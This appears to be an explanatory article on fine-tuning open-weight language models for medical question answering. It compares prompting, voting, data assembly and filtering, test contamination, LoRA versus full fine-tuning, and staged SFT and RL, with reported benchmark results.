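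According to Toolome's directory entry *LingSante-3.1-flash*, the model's MIT licence lets companies modify it and sell products based on it if they keep the copyright notice. Licences differ between open-weight models, so a developer should check a model's licence before training, especially if the finished model will be shared or sold.

### Worked examples in the prompt

A better prompt can raise a model's score without changing its weights. A common method is to put a few solved questions before the one the model has to answer. For the woman with tingling feet, the prompt might first show two other cases of anaemia with their answers. The examples show the model what form the answer should take. If they include explanations, they can also supply useful facts, such as the link between vitamin B12 and nerve damage.

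OpenMedLM (2024) showed that this approach could compete with the fine-tuned models of its time. It used Yi-34B, a general open-weight model, and combined worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and a vote among several answers. It scored 72.6% on MedQA, 2.4 points more than Meditron-70B, with about half as many parameters and no medical training. But Yi was also newer than Llama 2, the model Meditron was built on, so better prompting may not fully explain the lead.

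A fairer test applies prompting and fine-tuning to the same model. Ferrazzi, Soroa and Agerri (2025), in *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, did this in English, Italian and Spanish. They had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, write over 500,000 reasoning traces for MedQA and MedMCQA training questions, giving it the correct answers and passages from Wikipedia. They then used the traces both as worked examples in the prompt and as training data.

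A program chose the examples by turning each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picking the two training questions closest to the test question. The researchers also tried random examples. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on the English MedQA questions.

| What the model was given | Score |
|---|---|
| Two random questions with answers only | 62.5% |
| Two similar questions with answers only | 67.1% |
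| Two random questions with reasoning traces | 69.1% |
| Fine-tuning on the traces, no examples | 71.7% |
| Two similar questions with reasoning traces | 75.6% |
| Fine-tuning and two similar questions with traces | 76.7% |

Putting relevant traces in the prompt beat fine-tuning by 3.9 points. Random traces did worse than fine-tuning, so prompting's advantage depended on the traces being relevant. Combining the two methods gave the best score, but it beat prompting alone by only 1.1 points, or about 14 questions, which could easily be chance.

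The advantage of similar examples may come partly from how examinations are written. Licensing questions often test the same point in slightly different words, so the closest training question may come with an explanation that nearly answers the test question. A doctor treating a real patient doesn't have a similar collection of nearly identical solved cases.

Ferrazzi and colleagues tested whether the gains carried over to MedExpQA, a separate set of 622 examination questions that supplied none of the examples or training data. Fine-tuning gained an average of 4.8 points across two models, and traces in the prompt gained 4.3 points for the same two, so the methods were about equal. They report that fine-tuning helped more, but they compare its 4.8 points with the average gain from traces in the prompt across ten models, which was 1.8.

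Combining fine-tuning with traces in the prompt did not help on MedExpQA either. Averaged over the three languages, Qwen3-8B scored 68.0% with traces in the prompt, 67.2% after fine-tuning and 65.7% with both. These differences are small for a test of this size, but they give no reason to expect the combination to work best on unfamiliar questions.

The choice between the two methods could depend on the resources each needs. Fine-tuning took an hour and a half on two data-centre chips and did not have to be repeated. Prompting needs no training, but it requires keeping the collection of solved questions and searching it for each query, and it makes each query longer.

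### Taking a vote

Another method is the vote over many answers to the same question, which is how Codex and Llama 2 passed MedQA.

Voting helps when the correct answer is the model's most frequent one, even if it appears less than half the time. Suppose a model chooses the correct option in 45% of its attempts and the three wrong ones in 25%, 20% and 10%. A vote over 100 attempts is then almost always right. If the correct option instead appears in 35% of attempts and one wrong option in 45%, the vote is usually wrong. Voting therefore raises the score only if the model's most frequent answers are right more often than not.

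A vote can also combine different models, but Nananukul and Kejriwal found little benefit. Their twelve main models voting together got 88.0% of the questions in the four datasets right, compared with 88.3% for the best single model. When they tried every possible group, the best one had four models, scored 89.4% and cost about three times as much as the best single model. But they could only pick this group after seeing the results, so the real benefit would probably be smaller. Among the six smaller models, no group beat the best member.

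### A fair starting score

These methods make it easy to exaggerate the gain from fine-tuning, because the starting model's score depends so much on the prompt. For example, Ferrazzi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to 71.6% on the English MedQA questions, and that result can be compared with three different starting scores.

| How the starting model was tested | Starting score | Apparent gain from fine-tuning |
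|---|---|---|
| Two random examples, answers only | 60.6% | 11.0 points |
| Two similar examples, answers only | 63.1% | 8.5 points |
| The prompt used by Nananukul and Kejriwal | 67.5% | 4.1 points |

The two lower starting scores come from a prompt that told the model not to give any reasoning, while the fine-tuned model was free to reason, so part of the 8.5-point gain may come from the reasoning itself. The 4.1-point gain is not exact either, because the highest starting score comes from a different team with its own set-up. A more direct comparison, which is missing, would ask the original model to reason, without examples, on the same equipment.

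Scores from outside servers need particular care. Nananukul and Kejriwal measured 85.5% on MedQA for MedGemma 4B, which they accessed through another company's service. Ferrazzi and colleagues got 55.5% from a model of the same name with two plain examples, and 67.2% when the examples included relevant traces. A ban on reasoning might explain much of the 30-point gap between 85.5% and 55.5%, but even the 67.2% score is 18 points lower than Nananukul and Kejriwal's. The two teams may not have tested exactly the same model.

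The safest approach is to download the weights and test that exact copy before training it. The developer should let the model reason, try a few good prompts on questions outside the final test, and save the best prompt with all the settings. Nananukul and Kejriwal, who used outside servers, recorded the model identifier, settings and time of every request. If fine-tuning cannot beat the starting model with its best prompt, the developer can use that prompt and skip the training.

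## Assembling the training data

Fine-tuning needs a large set of medical questions with good answers. Developers usually start with public examination questions, but the answer is often just a letter, so they have a teacher model write explanations and sometimes new questions. Two common problems are mistakes by the teacher model and copies of the test questions in the training data.

### Kinds of data

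Most examination datasets include a training split, a set of questions reserved for training. This split has 10,178 questions in MedQA and 182,822 in MedMCQA. These questions are the closest match to the test, and the answer key lets a developer check any explanation a model writes for them. The questions can teach medical facts, but they also teach what examiners like to ask and what form the answer should take.

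Clinical guidelines and textbooks cover material that examinations may miss, such as detailed treatment recommendations. A developer can use these texts for continued pretraining and also have a model turn them into questions.

Sets such as HealthSearchQA, a collection of common health searches, contain patients' questions in everyday language, with no answer key. These questions can prepare a model to talk to the public, but there is little reason to expect them to raise an examination score.

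A language model can also write new cases. Given the case of the woman with tingling feet, it might write one about a man who lacks vitamin B12 after stomach surgery. These synthetic cases cost little to produce and can fill gaps in the other data, but any mistakes the model makes go into the training set.

A teacher model can add a reasoning trace to any of these questions. In the sample case, a model learns little from the letter "B" alone, but an explanation of how B12 deficiency damages nerves could help it answer other questions.

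### Building the MeditronFO dataset

MeditronFO, from the Swiss university EPFL, first appeared in May 2026 and has since been revised. It is a useful case because Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues report how many training examples they removed at each step.

The dataset has four parts. The first is a set of curated questions that combines public sets such as MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA with African medical questions and two collections of patient questions. The other three are synthetic examination questions, questions based on guidelines, and short cases modelled on ones that clinicians wrote to make language models give wrong answers.

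OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b wrote all the new questions. For each synthetic examination question, it read five randomly chosen examples and wrote one more. For the guideline questions, it read a complete guideline and wrote about ten multiple-choice cases that could be answered from it. The 14,192 guidelines came from 16 sources, and about half of the guidelines were from the website Drugs.com.

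The four clinicians who narrowed the rule against "outdated" treatments also changed the instructions to ask for more detail about the setting and the course of the illness, and removed wording that assumed the patient was in the United States.

The same model then acted as the teacher and answered every question. For questions with an answer key, the researchers used rejection sampling. They let the teacher try up to eight times, kept only an answer that matched the key, and dropped the question if all eight attempts failed.

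| Part of the dataset | Rows at the start | Matched a test question | Malformed | Teacher never matched the key | Final rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated questions | 216,285 | 4,113 | 214 | 16,420 | 195,538 |
| Synthetic examination questions | 214,648 | 59 | 16,131 | 13,918 | 184,540 |
| Guideline questions | 145,367 | 7 | 3,947 | 11,646 | 129,767 |
| Synthetic cases | 24,061 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 24,043 |
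| Total | 600,361 | 4,197 | 20,292 | 41,984 | 533,888 |

Most of the malformed rows were multiple-choice questions that gpt-oss-120b wrote without options. The synthetic cases have no answer key, so rejection sampling could not filter them.

### Errors in the teacher's answers

Rejection sampling with eight attempts is a lenient filter. A model that guessed at random among four options would choose the correct answer at least once on 90% of questions (1 − 0.75^8). *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a similar method with up to 20 retries, where random guessing would succeed on more than 99% of questions. Because the filter checks only the final letter, it can keep bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer.

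Filtering by the answer key also depends on the key being correct. The teacher never matched the key on 8.4% of the curated multiple-choice questions, and on most of these every recorded attempt gave the same other letter. Some of these keys are probably wrong, so dropping those questions improves the dataset. The remaining questions are ones the teacher gets wrong, and dropping them removes facts it could not have taught anyway.

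For the synthetic multiple-choice questions, gpt-oss-120b wrote both the answer key and the answer, so a match shows only that its outputs are consistent. Its answers failed to match its own keys on 7.7% of the synthetic examination questions, almost as often as they failed to match human-written keys.

One clinician reviewed 60 examples from an earlier version of the dataset and rejected ten, or 16.7%. Six of the ten contained factual errors and four contained unsafe recommendations. With so few examples, the true rejection rate could be from 9% to 28%. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues then regenerated answers that had been cut off and began dropping questions on which the teacher model's answer never matched the answer key.

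Two other language models checked a sample of the final version and flagged 12.2% and 9.7% of it. The same two models had flagged 26 and 19 of the 60 earlier examples, so the final version is probably cleaner, although the later sample also includes questions written by people. Even the lower rate would mean more than 50,000 doubtful examples in the full dataset. The models are also unreliable reviewers, since each found only three of the six factual errors the clinician had found.

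*MedReason* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tried to prevent factual errors while the teacher model was generating its text. The paper gives an example from an earlier dataset, in which GPT-4o was asked which common treatment for acute respiratory distress syndrome (a severe lung failure) has not been proven effective. The correct answer was inhaled nitric oxide, but GPT-4o's explanation supported early steroids, which contradicts clinical guidelines.

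One method uses a knowledge graph, a database of links between diseases, symptoms, drugs and other medical concepts. A program finds the shortest chains of links between the terms in a question and those in its answer. One chain links difficulty walking to ataxia, a loss of coordination, and then to a type of brain tumour. GPT-4o writes an explanation using the most relevant chains, then tries to answer the question from that explanation alone. If its answer is wrong, the researchers discard the explanation. They kept 32,682 of 45,725 explanations.

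This last filter raised the average score of a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B by 1.1 points. Doctors from seven specialties generally preferred the new explanations to those in the earlier dataset, but training on the earlier dataset gave a higher MedQA score, 70.2% compared with 68.4%. This suggests that reasoning that doctors prefer does not always produce a higher examination score, though the datasets also differ in size and in their questions, which may account for the gap.

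### Results for six starting models

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues fine-tuned five fully open models and Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, on the final MeditronFO dataset. They tested each model on MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and MedXpertQA before and after fine-tuning. They also used IFEval, a general test of whether a model follows simple instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit.

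| Starting model | MedQA | Average of four medical tests | Change in average | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 61.9% → 71.1% | 50.60% → 55.88% | +5.28 | 63.4% → 42.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 65.8% → 72.3% | 52.06% → 56.98% | +4.92 | 69.3% → 71.9% |
| Apertus-8B | 52.1% → 60.7% | 46.49% → 49.81% | +3.32 | 70.1% → 38.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.9% → 78.2% | 58.68% → 59.26% | +0.58 | 74.7% → 54.7% |
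| EuroLLM-22B | 65.3% → 64.7% | 53.01% → 53.18% | +0.17 | 71.2% → 65.6% |
| EuroLLM-9B | 48.0% → 50.4% | 44.56% → 44.41% | −0.15 | 59.2% → 41.6% |

None of the six came close to the target of 89% on MedQA. The changes in average score for Gemma and the two EuroLLM models are too small to distinguish from chance.

Much of OLMo's gain comes from the format of its answers. The scoring program looked for a letter after the word "Answer" and counted a reply as wrong if it found none. Before fine-tuning, it found no letter in 6.4% of OLMo's replies. With a less strict program, OLMo's gain falls from 4.92 points to 1.66. The gains for the two Apertus models hardly change, so they probably come from better answers.

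A low starting score does not explain which models improved. EuroLLM-22B and OLMo began with similar MedQA scores, but EuroLLM-22B gained nothing under either scoring program. Gemma began with the highest score, so it had less room to improve. The researchers also trained it at a tenth of the learning rate they used for Apertus, which makes each training step change the weights less. But Gemma still lost 20 points on instruction following, so gentle training is at best a partial explanation.

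Gemma could have improved much more. Google built MedGemma 27B from the same starting model, and it scored 87.4% on MedQA in the same tests, 10.5 points above Gemma. Google has not published the training data, so outside researchers cannot tell whether MedGemma had better data, better training or more exposure to the test questions.

The loss of instruction following matters in practice because a hospital may need replies in a fixed format. Part of the loss comes from the teacher's style. Replacing gpt-oss-120b with Qwen3.8-27B as the teacher for the Apertus models removed about a third of it. The switch did not change the smaller model's average medical score but lowered the larger model's by 1.9 points.

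### Which parts of the data helped

To find out what each part of the dataset contributed, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues trained the two Apertus models again with one part missing each time, an experiment called an ablation. These are the averages over the four medical tests.

| Training data | Apertus-8B | Apertus-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.49% | 50.60% |
| Full dataset | 49.81% | 55.88% |
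| Without the curated questions | 47.62% | 52.49% |
| Without the synthetic examination questions | 48.77% | 54.85% |
| Without the guideline questions | 50.35% | 55.15% |
| Without the synthetic cases | 49.45% | 55.68% |
| Curated questions only | 49.02% | 54.07% |

Removing the curated questions was the only change that clearly lowered the score. The others changed it by about a point or less, and two training runs on the full dataset differed by 0.65 points.

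The curated questions alone produced about three-quarters of the gain for the small model and two-thirds for the large one, with less than a quarter of the training steps. The nearly 130,000 guideline questions made no measurable difference. Guidelines may still be useful to a medical model, since the four tests may rarely cover their contents.

The curated questions may help mainly because they resemble the tests. MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA supplied training questions, but MedXpertQA did not. Apertus-8B scored 15.1% on MedXpertQA with or without the curated questions. Without them, Apertus-70B lost 1.3 points on MedXpertQA, compared with 5.7 on MedQA.

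### How much data a model needs

In *m1*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) obtained large gains from only 1,000 reasoning traces. They started with 196,157 public questions, mostly from MedMCQA, and had two Qwen2.5 models try them all. They dropped every question that either model answered correctly, which left 37,816. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, then wrote a trace for each remaining question. They kept the traces that reached the correct answer and removed duplicates and test questions, which left 23,493. From these they chose 1,000 that covered a balanced range of medical topics and source datasets.

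| Starting model | MedQA before training | After 1,000 traces | After 23,493 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.5% | 71.0% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 74.9% | 83.5% | Not reported |

The starting scores come from models already prompted to reason, so the gains are not just the effect of letting them reason. For the smaller model, the first 1,000 traces added 6.5 points and the next 22,000 or so added only 4.8.

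Apertus-8B gained 8.6 points on MedQA after training on 533,888 examples, and Qwen2.5 32B gained the same amount after training on 1,000. The starting models, teachers and training methods all differ, so this does not show that the smaller dataset is better. But a developer with a capable starting model can reasonably try a thousand good examples before paying for half a million.

Huang and colleagues attribute part of their success to choosing difficult and varied questions. In a separate comparison, a model trained on their chosen 1,000 questions scored 70.2% on MedQA, while one trained on a random 1,000 scored 66.5%. But the chosen set contained far more questions from MedQA itself.

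| How they chose the 1,000 traces | Number from MedQA | MedQA score |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult, balanced by topic | 52 | 66.4% |
| Random | 61 | 66.5% |
| Difficult, otherwise random | 78 | 68.7% |
| Difficult, balanced by topic and source | 274 | 70.2% |

The score rises with the number of MedQA questions, so much of the improvement may come from training on questions from the same examination used for testing. But four scores are too few to be sure, and the chosen set also beat the random one by an average of 1.8 points across all the researchers' tests.

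More data can also make a model worse. BrainHealthAI made *BrainMed-8B-SFT* by fine-tuning HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, which was already a medical model, on 44,351 reasoning traces. When BrainHealthAI tested both models with the same method, the new model scored 72.1% on MedQA, down from 77.9% for the original. One possible reason, which BrainHealthAI has not tested, is that HuatuoGPT-o1 had already been trained on some of the same data and then with RL, and the extra fine-tuning undid part of that training.

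### Whether fine-tuning adds knowledge

After fine-tuning on the 1,000 traces, Qwen2.5 32B correctly answered about 110 more of the 1,273 MedQA test questions. The model probably already contained most of the facts needed for those additional answers, and fine-tuning improved its use of them. So few examples are unlikely to have supplied the missing facts for so many questions on different topics.

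Yan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?*, tested this idea by sorting questions from MedQA and MedMCQA by medical specialty to create a dataset called S-MedQA. They fine-tuned models on one specialty at a time and tested them on six. If fine-tuning mainly taught facts, a model trained on cardiology should have improved most on cardiology.

Training a model on one specialty usually did not give it the best score on that specialty. On cardiology questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.0% before training, 69.3% after training on cardiology and 69.9% after training on neurology. Yan and colleagues write that no model did best on its own specialty, but in their results the neurology model had the highest score on neurology.

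The individual comparisons mean little because each specialty has only 74 to 102 test questions, but the averages are more informative. Before training, Llama averaged 65.5% across the six specialties. After training, it averaged 71.3% on the specialty it had trained on and 71.6% on the others, so the gain carried over to subjects it had not practised.

The specialties differ in content. On average, the training questions contained 63.4% of the specialist terms in the test questions from the same specialty, but only 32.8% of those from another. Yan and colleagues also found that training on any specialty raised the probability of medical terms from all six, while training on social science questions lowered it. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly shifts a model from general text towards medicine. The higher probabilities are only indirect evidence of this, since a model can become more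 likely to use a term without learning more about the disease.

However, when Yan and colleagues trained Llama on all six specialties together, its average rose to 75.1%, 2.3 points higher than with training on the best single specialty. A general shift towards medicine should need only a few examples, so the extra gain may come from facts in the larger dataset.

Huang and colleagues argue that missing knowledge is the main limit on their models. In one case, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 traces wrote a long argument but failed because it lacked the fact that the anterior ethmoidal artery, which supplies part of the nose, belongs to the internal carotid system. The version trained on 23,493 traces got this fact right, and so did the 32-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000. But the paper does not show that the larger training set contained the fact, and the bigger model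 could have learned it in pretraining.

Outside medicine, *Injecting New Knowledge into Large Language Models via Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Mecklenburg et al., 2024) used fine-tuning to teach a model about recent sporting events, which shows that the method can add facts. But *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) found that a model learned unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones. As it learned the unfamiliar facts, it also made more mistakes about things it had known before.

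This could be a problem for m1, which selects questions that the starting model got wrong. However, these difficult questions worked slightly better than random ones, averaging 58.8% compared with 57.9% for sets of the same size. A wrong answer does not always mean that the model lacks the fact, because the error may come from bad reasoning.

Examination scores cannot easily show whether fine-tuning teaches a model new facts or helps it use what it already knows. *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the usual tests mix questions that need reasoning with questions that need only recall, so a higher score could come from either. The evidence suggests that small datasets mainly help a model use existing knowledge, and that larger ones may add some facts. A hospital that needs a model to know a new drug or a local guideline should therefore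 test for that knowledge directly.

### Test questions in the training data

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues removed 4,197 rows because they matched a test question. A program first looked for training questions that shared a run of eight tokens with a test question. Many such matches are harmless, because different cases often begin with the same words about a patient's age and symptoms. The program therefore compared the full texts and removed a row only if about half or more of the text was the same.

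A check found 126 rows that matched MedQA test questions. If each matched a different question, the dataset would have contained about a tenth of the test. All 126 were among the curated questions, which came from public datasets.

Test questions can end up in the training data even when a developer uses only official training splits, because medical datasets often borrow from the same examinations. Vitabile and colleagues found MedQA training questions in the MedXpertQA test set and MedMCQA training questions in the AfriMed-QA test set. They left out the overlapping test questions when scoring their models. A developer can do this after training, but the scores then cover a smaller test than the one other teams use.

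Reworded questions are harder to find. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues removed test questions only after gpt-oss-120b had written the synthetic ones. The model could therefore have been given a test question as an example and written a new question on the same point, worded differently enough to pass the check.

Comparing meanings as well as words can catch some of these. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a search that found twelve pairs of training and test questions with very similar meanings. Eight pairs shared only common medical phrases, and the researchers removed the other four. Their model scored 73.0% on 100 new questions written by physicians, compared with an average of 75.1% on the usual tests. They say this rules out memorisation, but a score on 100 questions is uncertain by about nine points in each direction, and the new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones.

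The MedReason dataset is an example of how test questions spread when developers reuse each other's data. BrainHealthAI combined MedReason with a second set of reasoning traces and counted the rows that overlap with common tests.

| Test | Questions | Overlapping training rows |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (medical part) | 103 | 30 |
| MMLU-Pro (medical part) | 1,535 | 340 |
| MedBullets | 308 | 35 |
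| MedXpertQA | 1,449 | 15 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 1 |

BrainHealthAI attributes the overlap to MedReason, and the MedReason paper partly supports this. Wu and colleagues write in the main text that they used only the training set from each dataset. But in the appendix they write that they put 666 questions from MedXpertQA and 57 from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, into the training data and kept the rest for testing. A clean split would leave no overlap with the test questions, so either some questions ended up in both parts, or copies came in with the second set of traces, which could also explain the overlap with MedBullets.

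The overlap casts particular doubt on the gains on Humanity's Last Exam. After training on MedReason, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters went from 15 to 25 correct answers on the exam's 103 medical questions, but up to 30 of those questions may have been in the training data. The gains on MedQA are much more reliable, because only one training row overlaps with that test.

Overlap does not always raise a score by much. BrainHealthAI's *BrainMed-8B* reports a related model's scores with and without the overlapping questions. Leaving them out lowered the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 10.7% to 6.9%, but lowered the MMLU-Pro score only from 65.7% to 65.4%.

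Cleaning the medical data also does nothing about test questions that the starting model read during pretraining.

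## Running the training

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights many thousands of times, each time to make the target answers slightly more probable. The developer decides how large to make each adjustment, how many weights to train, how many times to use each example, and whether to follow with reinforcement learning.

### The SFT objective

For a prompt *x* and a target answer with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, SFT minimises a quantity called the loss:

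L(θ) = −Σₜ log *p*_θ(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here θ is the model's weights, and *p*_θ is the probability the model assigns to an answer token given the prompt and the preceding answer tokens. The negative logarithm is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.61 for 0.01. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so minimizing the loss maximizes the probability of the whole answer.

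The model reads the prompt, but the loss excludes the prompt's tokens. Christophe, Kanithi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Med42* so that their medical models would learn to write answers rather than questions. Including the prompt would also waste much of the training. A MedQA question averages about 117 tokens, so if the answer were a single letter, over 99% of the terms in the loss would come from the question.

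A reasoning trace also reduces the answer letter's share of the training loss. In a 700-token target, the final "B" supplies one term out of 700, so nearly all the training goes into reproducing the teacher's explanation, which turns out to be useful. In *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on several kinds of target.

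| Target answer | Average length of replies | MedQA score |
|---|---|---|
| No medical training | Not reported | 58.7% |
| Correct option only | Not reported | 60.0% |
| Short written answer | 82 tokens | 65.2% |
| Simple reasoning, then the answer | 281 tokens | 66.6% |
| Long reasoning that revises its mistakes | 712 tokens | 69.0% |

Training on the correct option alone barely helped. The other three versions also used questions rewritten without options, so they differed from this one in more than target length.

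### One example, one step

The program appends the target explanation to the case of the woman with tingling feet and runs both through the model. The model predicts each token of the explanation from the correct preceding text, even where it would have written something else.

Suppose the target has only three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. The loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 1.61, or about 2.53. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. A second algorithm, the optimiser, moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. If the three probabilities rise to 0.55, 0.82 and 0.25, the loss falls to 2.18.

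The learning rate controls how far the weights move. If it is too low, the model learns little in the time available. If it is too high, the weights overshoot and the model can lose abilities it already had.

Each training step averages the loss over a batch of examples. Chen, Cai and colleagues used batches of 128 and went through their data three times. For 20,000 reasoning traces, that is about 470 steps.

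### Training all the weights or a small adapter

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, so it needs a lot of memory to store several extra numbers for each weight during training. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this cost. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix *W* as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*:

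*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*)*BA*

The rank *r* is the number of columns in *B* and rows in *A*, and α is a constant that scales the change. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, *B* is 4,096 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,096, so training changes 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. *B* starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins. A hospital could keep one copy of a model in memory with several small adapters for different jobs.

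A small adapter can make only a limited range of changes. Christophe and colleagues compared the two methods on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

| Test | LoRA, rank 8 | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59.1% | 61.5% |
| MedMCQA | 54.7% | 60.9% |
| PubMedQA | 75.8% | 76.8% |
| US licensing practice questions | 68.3% | 71.9% |
| Medical subjects in MMLU | 76.7% | 76.7% |

The gap on MedMCQA is too large to be due to chance. But the comparison was probably unfair to LoRA, which needs a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Christophe and colleagues set it only twice as high, whereas Thinking Machines later found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. In *MedM-VL* (2025), a study of a model that reads medical images, full fine-tuning gave the best results, but raising LoRA's learning rate tenfold improved its results considerably.

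A larger test, on business rather than medical data, found almost no difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained nine Qwen3 and Llama models on 5,000 examples from each of four companies' tasks. Full fine-tuning reached an equal or lower loss on held-out examples in all 72 comparisons, but LoRA typically achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. The best learning rate for LoRA was 0.001 at every model size, about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Raising LoRA's rank helped up to about 64.

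LoRA does worse than full fine-tuning when there is more to learn than the adapter can hold. On a clinical note-writing task, Baseten (2025), where O'Neill and colleagues work, found that ranks of 8 and above matched full fine-tuning with up to 30,000 examples, but ranks 1 and 4 had begun to fall behind by then. LoRA is therefore a sensible default for a few thousand reasoning traces, while a developer with millions of examples should test full fine-tuning too. Thinking Machines also recommend adding adapters throughout the model, because using them only in the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, gave worse results.

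RL needs even less capacity, since a reward measures only how good an answer was. In one mathematics experiment, Thinking Machines estimated that 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supplied at most 320,000 bits of information. Even a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, and it matched full training.

### Where continued pretraining fits

Continued pretraining normally comes before SFT. It uses the same kind of loss, computed on every token because there is no prompt to leave out. It can help with languages that are less common in the original training data.

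Kawakami, Suzuki and Iwasawa built Preferred-MedLLM-Qwen-72B, a Japanese medical model described in *Stabilizing Reasoning in Medical LLMs with Continued Pretraining and Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2025). They continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5-72B on Japanese medical text, including explanations of national licensing questions from 2017 and earlier, then tested the model on the examinations from 2018 to 2022.

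This stage used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by compressing the frozen weights to 4 bits each. This reduces the weights of a 72-billion-parameter model from about 144 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits to about 36 gigabytes. The stage ran on four data-centre chips.

| Model | Answer only | Explanation, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80.2% | 71.0% |
| With continued pretraining | 86.7% | 83.4% |
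| With continued pretraining and standard preference training | 86.8% | 84.8% |
| Preferred-MedLLM-Qwen-72B | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 86.6% | 88.1% |

Continued pretraining added 6.5 points, but the model lost 3.3 of them when it had to explain its answer before giving it. To fix this, Kawakami and colleagues used preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. They ranked a verified explanation above the model's own correct responses, and those above its incorrect ones. The standard method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. Their version adds the SFT loss on the better response, and it eliminated the drop.

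The problem may be partly specific to base models, which have had no training in following instructions. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-72B improved from 80.2% to 82.2% when it explained its answers. Starting from that version might have reduced the problem.

It is also unclear how much of the 6.5-point gain came from general medical text rather than the examination explanations. The finished model scored only 68.4% on a Japanese translation of MedQA. Continued pretraining often adds less than 6.5 points. Meditron gained only about 3 points from it, and Jeong and colleagues found little consistent benefit in other medical models.

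### MedPsy, stage by stage

MedPsy is a useful case because Vitabile and colleagues report scores after every training stage. They used another language model to find the chosen answer letter in each full reply, so the gains are unlikely to come mainly from better-formatted answers.

| Stage | Training questions | MedQA, 4B | MedQA, 1.7B | MedXpertQA, 4B | MedXpertQA, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
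| Starting model | None | 70.9% | 47.2% | 16.7% | 11.6% |
| First SFT | 10.2 million | 82.4% | 64.0% | 26.2% | 17.1% |
| Second SFT | 138,531 | 84.3% | 68.8% | 28.7% | 18.9% |
| First RL | About 16,000 | 84.1% | 68.2% | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| Second RL | 2,439 (4B) or 4,317 (1.7B) | 84.4% | 75.1% | 30.6% | 21.3% |

The first SFT stage covered biology, medicine and health broadly. About 8.1 million of its questions came from a public synthetic dataset. Fleming-R1-32B, an open medical model, wrote the other 2.1 million, using health web pages as starting points. The second stage used training questions from real examinations, almost all from MedMCQA and MedQA. The teacher model, Baichuan-M3, wrote the target answers for both stages.

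SFT produced almost all of the larger model's gain on MedQA and about three-quarters of the smaller model's. It also produced the whole gain on HealthBench, where the 4B model's score rose from 63 to 74 after SFT and then stayed there.

The choice of teacher mattered more for conversation than for examinations. Vitabile and colleagues trained versions of the 4B model on the same 170,000 prompts, with answers from either Baichuan-M3 or Fleming-R1. The average examination scores differed by only 0.4 points, but the HealthBench score was 71 with Baichuan-M3 and 59.5 with Fleming-R1. A version trained on a mixture of both teachers' answers scored 60, losing nearly all of Baichuan-M3's advantage.

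Before RL, the researchers had each model try every question five times, then trained it only on those it got right at least once. During training, the algorithm compared the reward for each of the 16 answers to a question with the group's average. For example, if four answers were correct and twelve were wrong, and all included reasoning, the correct ones would earn 1 and the wrong ones 0.1, for an average of 0.325. Training would make the four correct answers more probable and the other twelve less so. The program skipped any group in which all 16 answers earned the same reward, because there was nothing to learn from comparing them.

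A simpler reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one worked about as well as the four-level reward, changing each model's average score by less than a point.

The second RL stage focused on the model's remaining mistakes. The model attempted every question another five times, and the researchers kept all the questions it never answered correctly. They added half as many that it usually got right. To test this selection, they also ran the stage with the same number of random questions. These results come from a simpler scoring program, so they differ slightly from those above.

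| Questions in the second RL stage | MedQA, 4B | MedQA, 1.7B | MedXpertQA, 4B | MedXpertQA, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly failed questions | 84.8% | 72.8% | 32.4% | 20.9% |
| Random questions | 85.3% | 74.7% | 27.4% | 18.9% |

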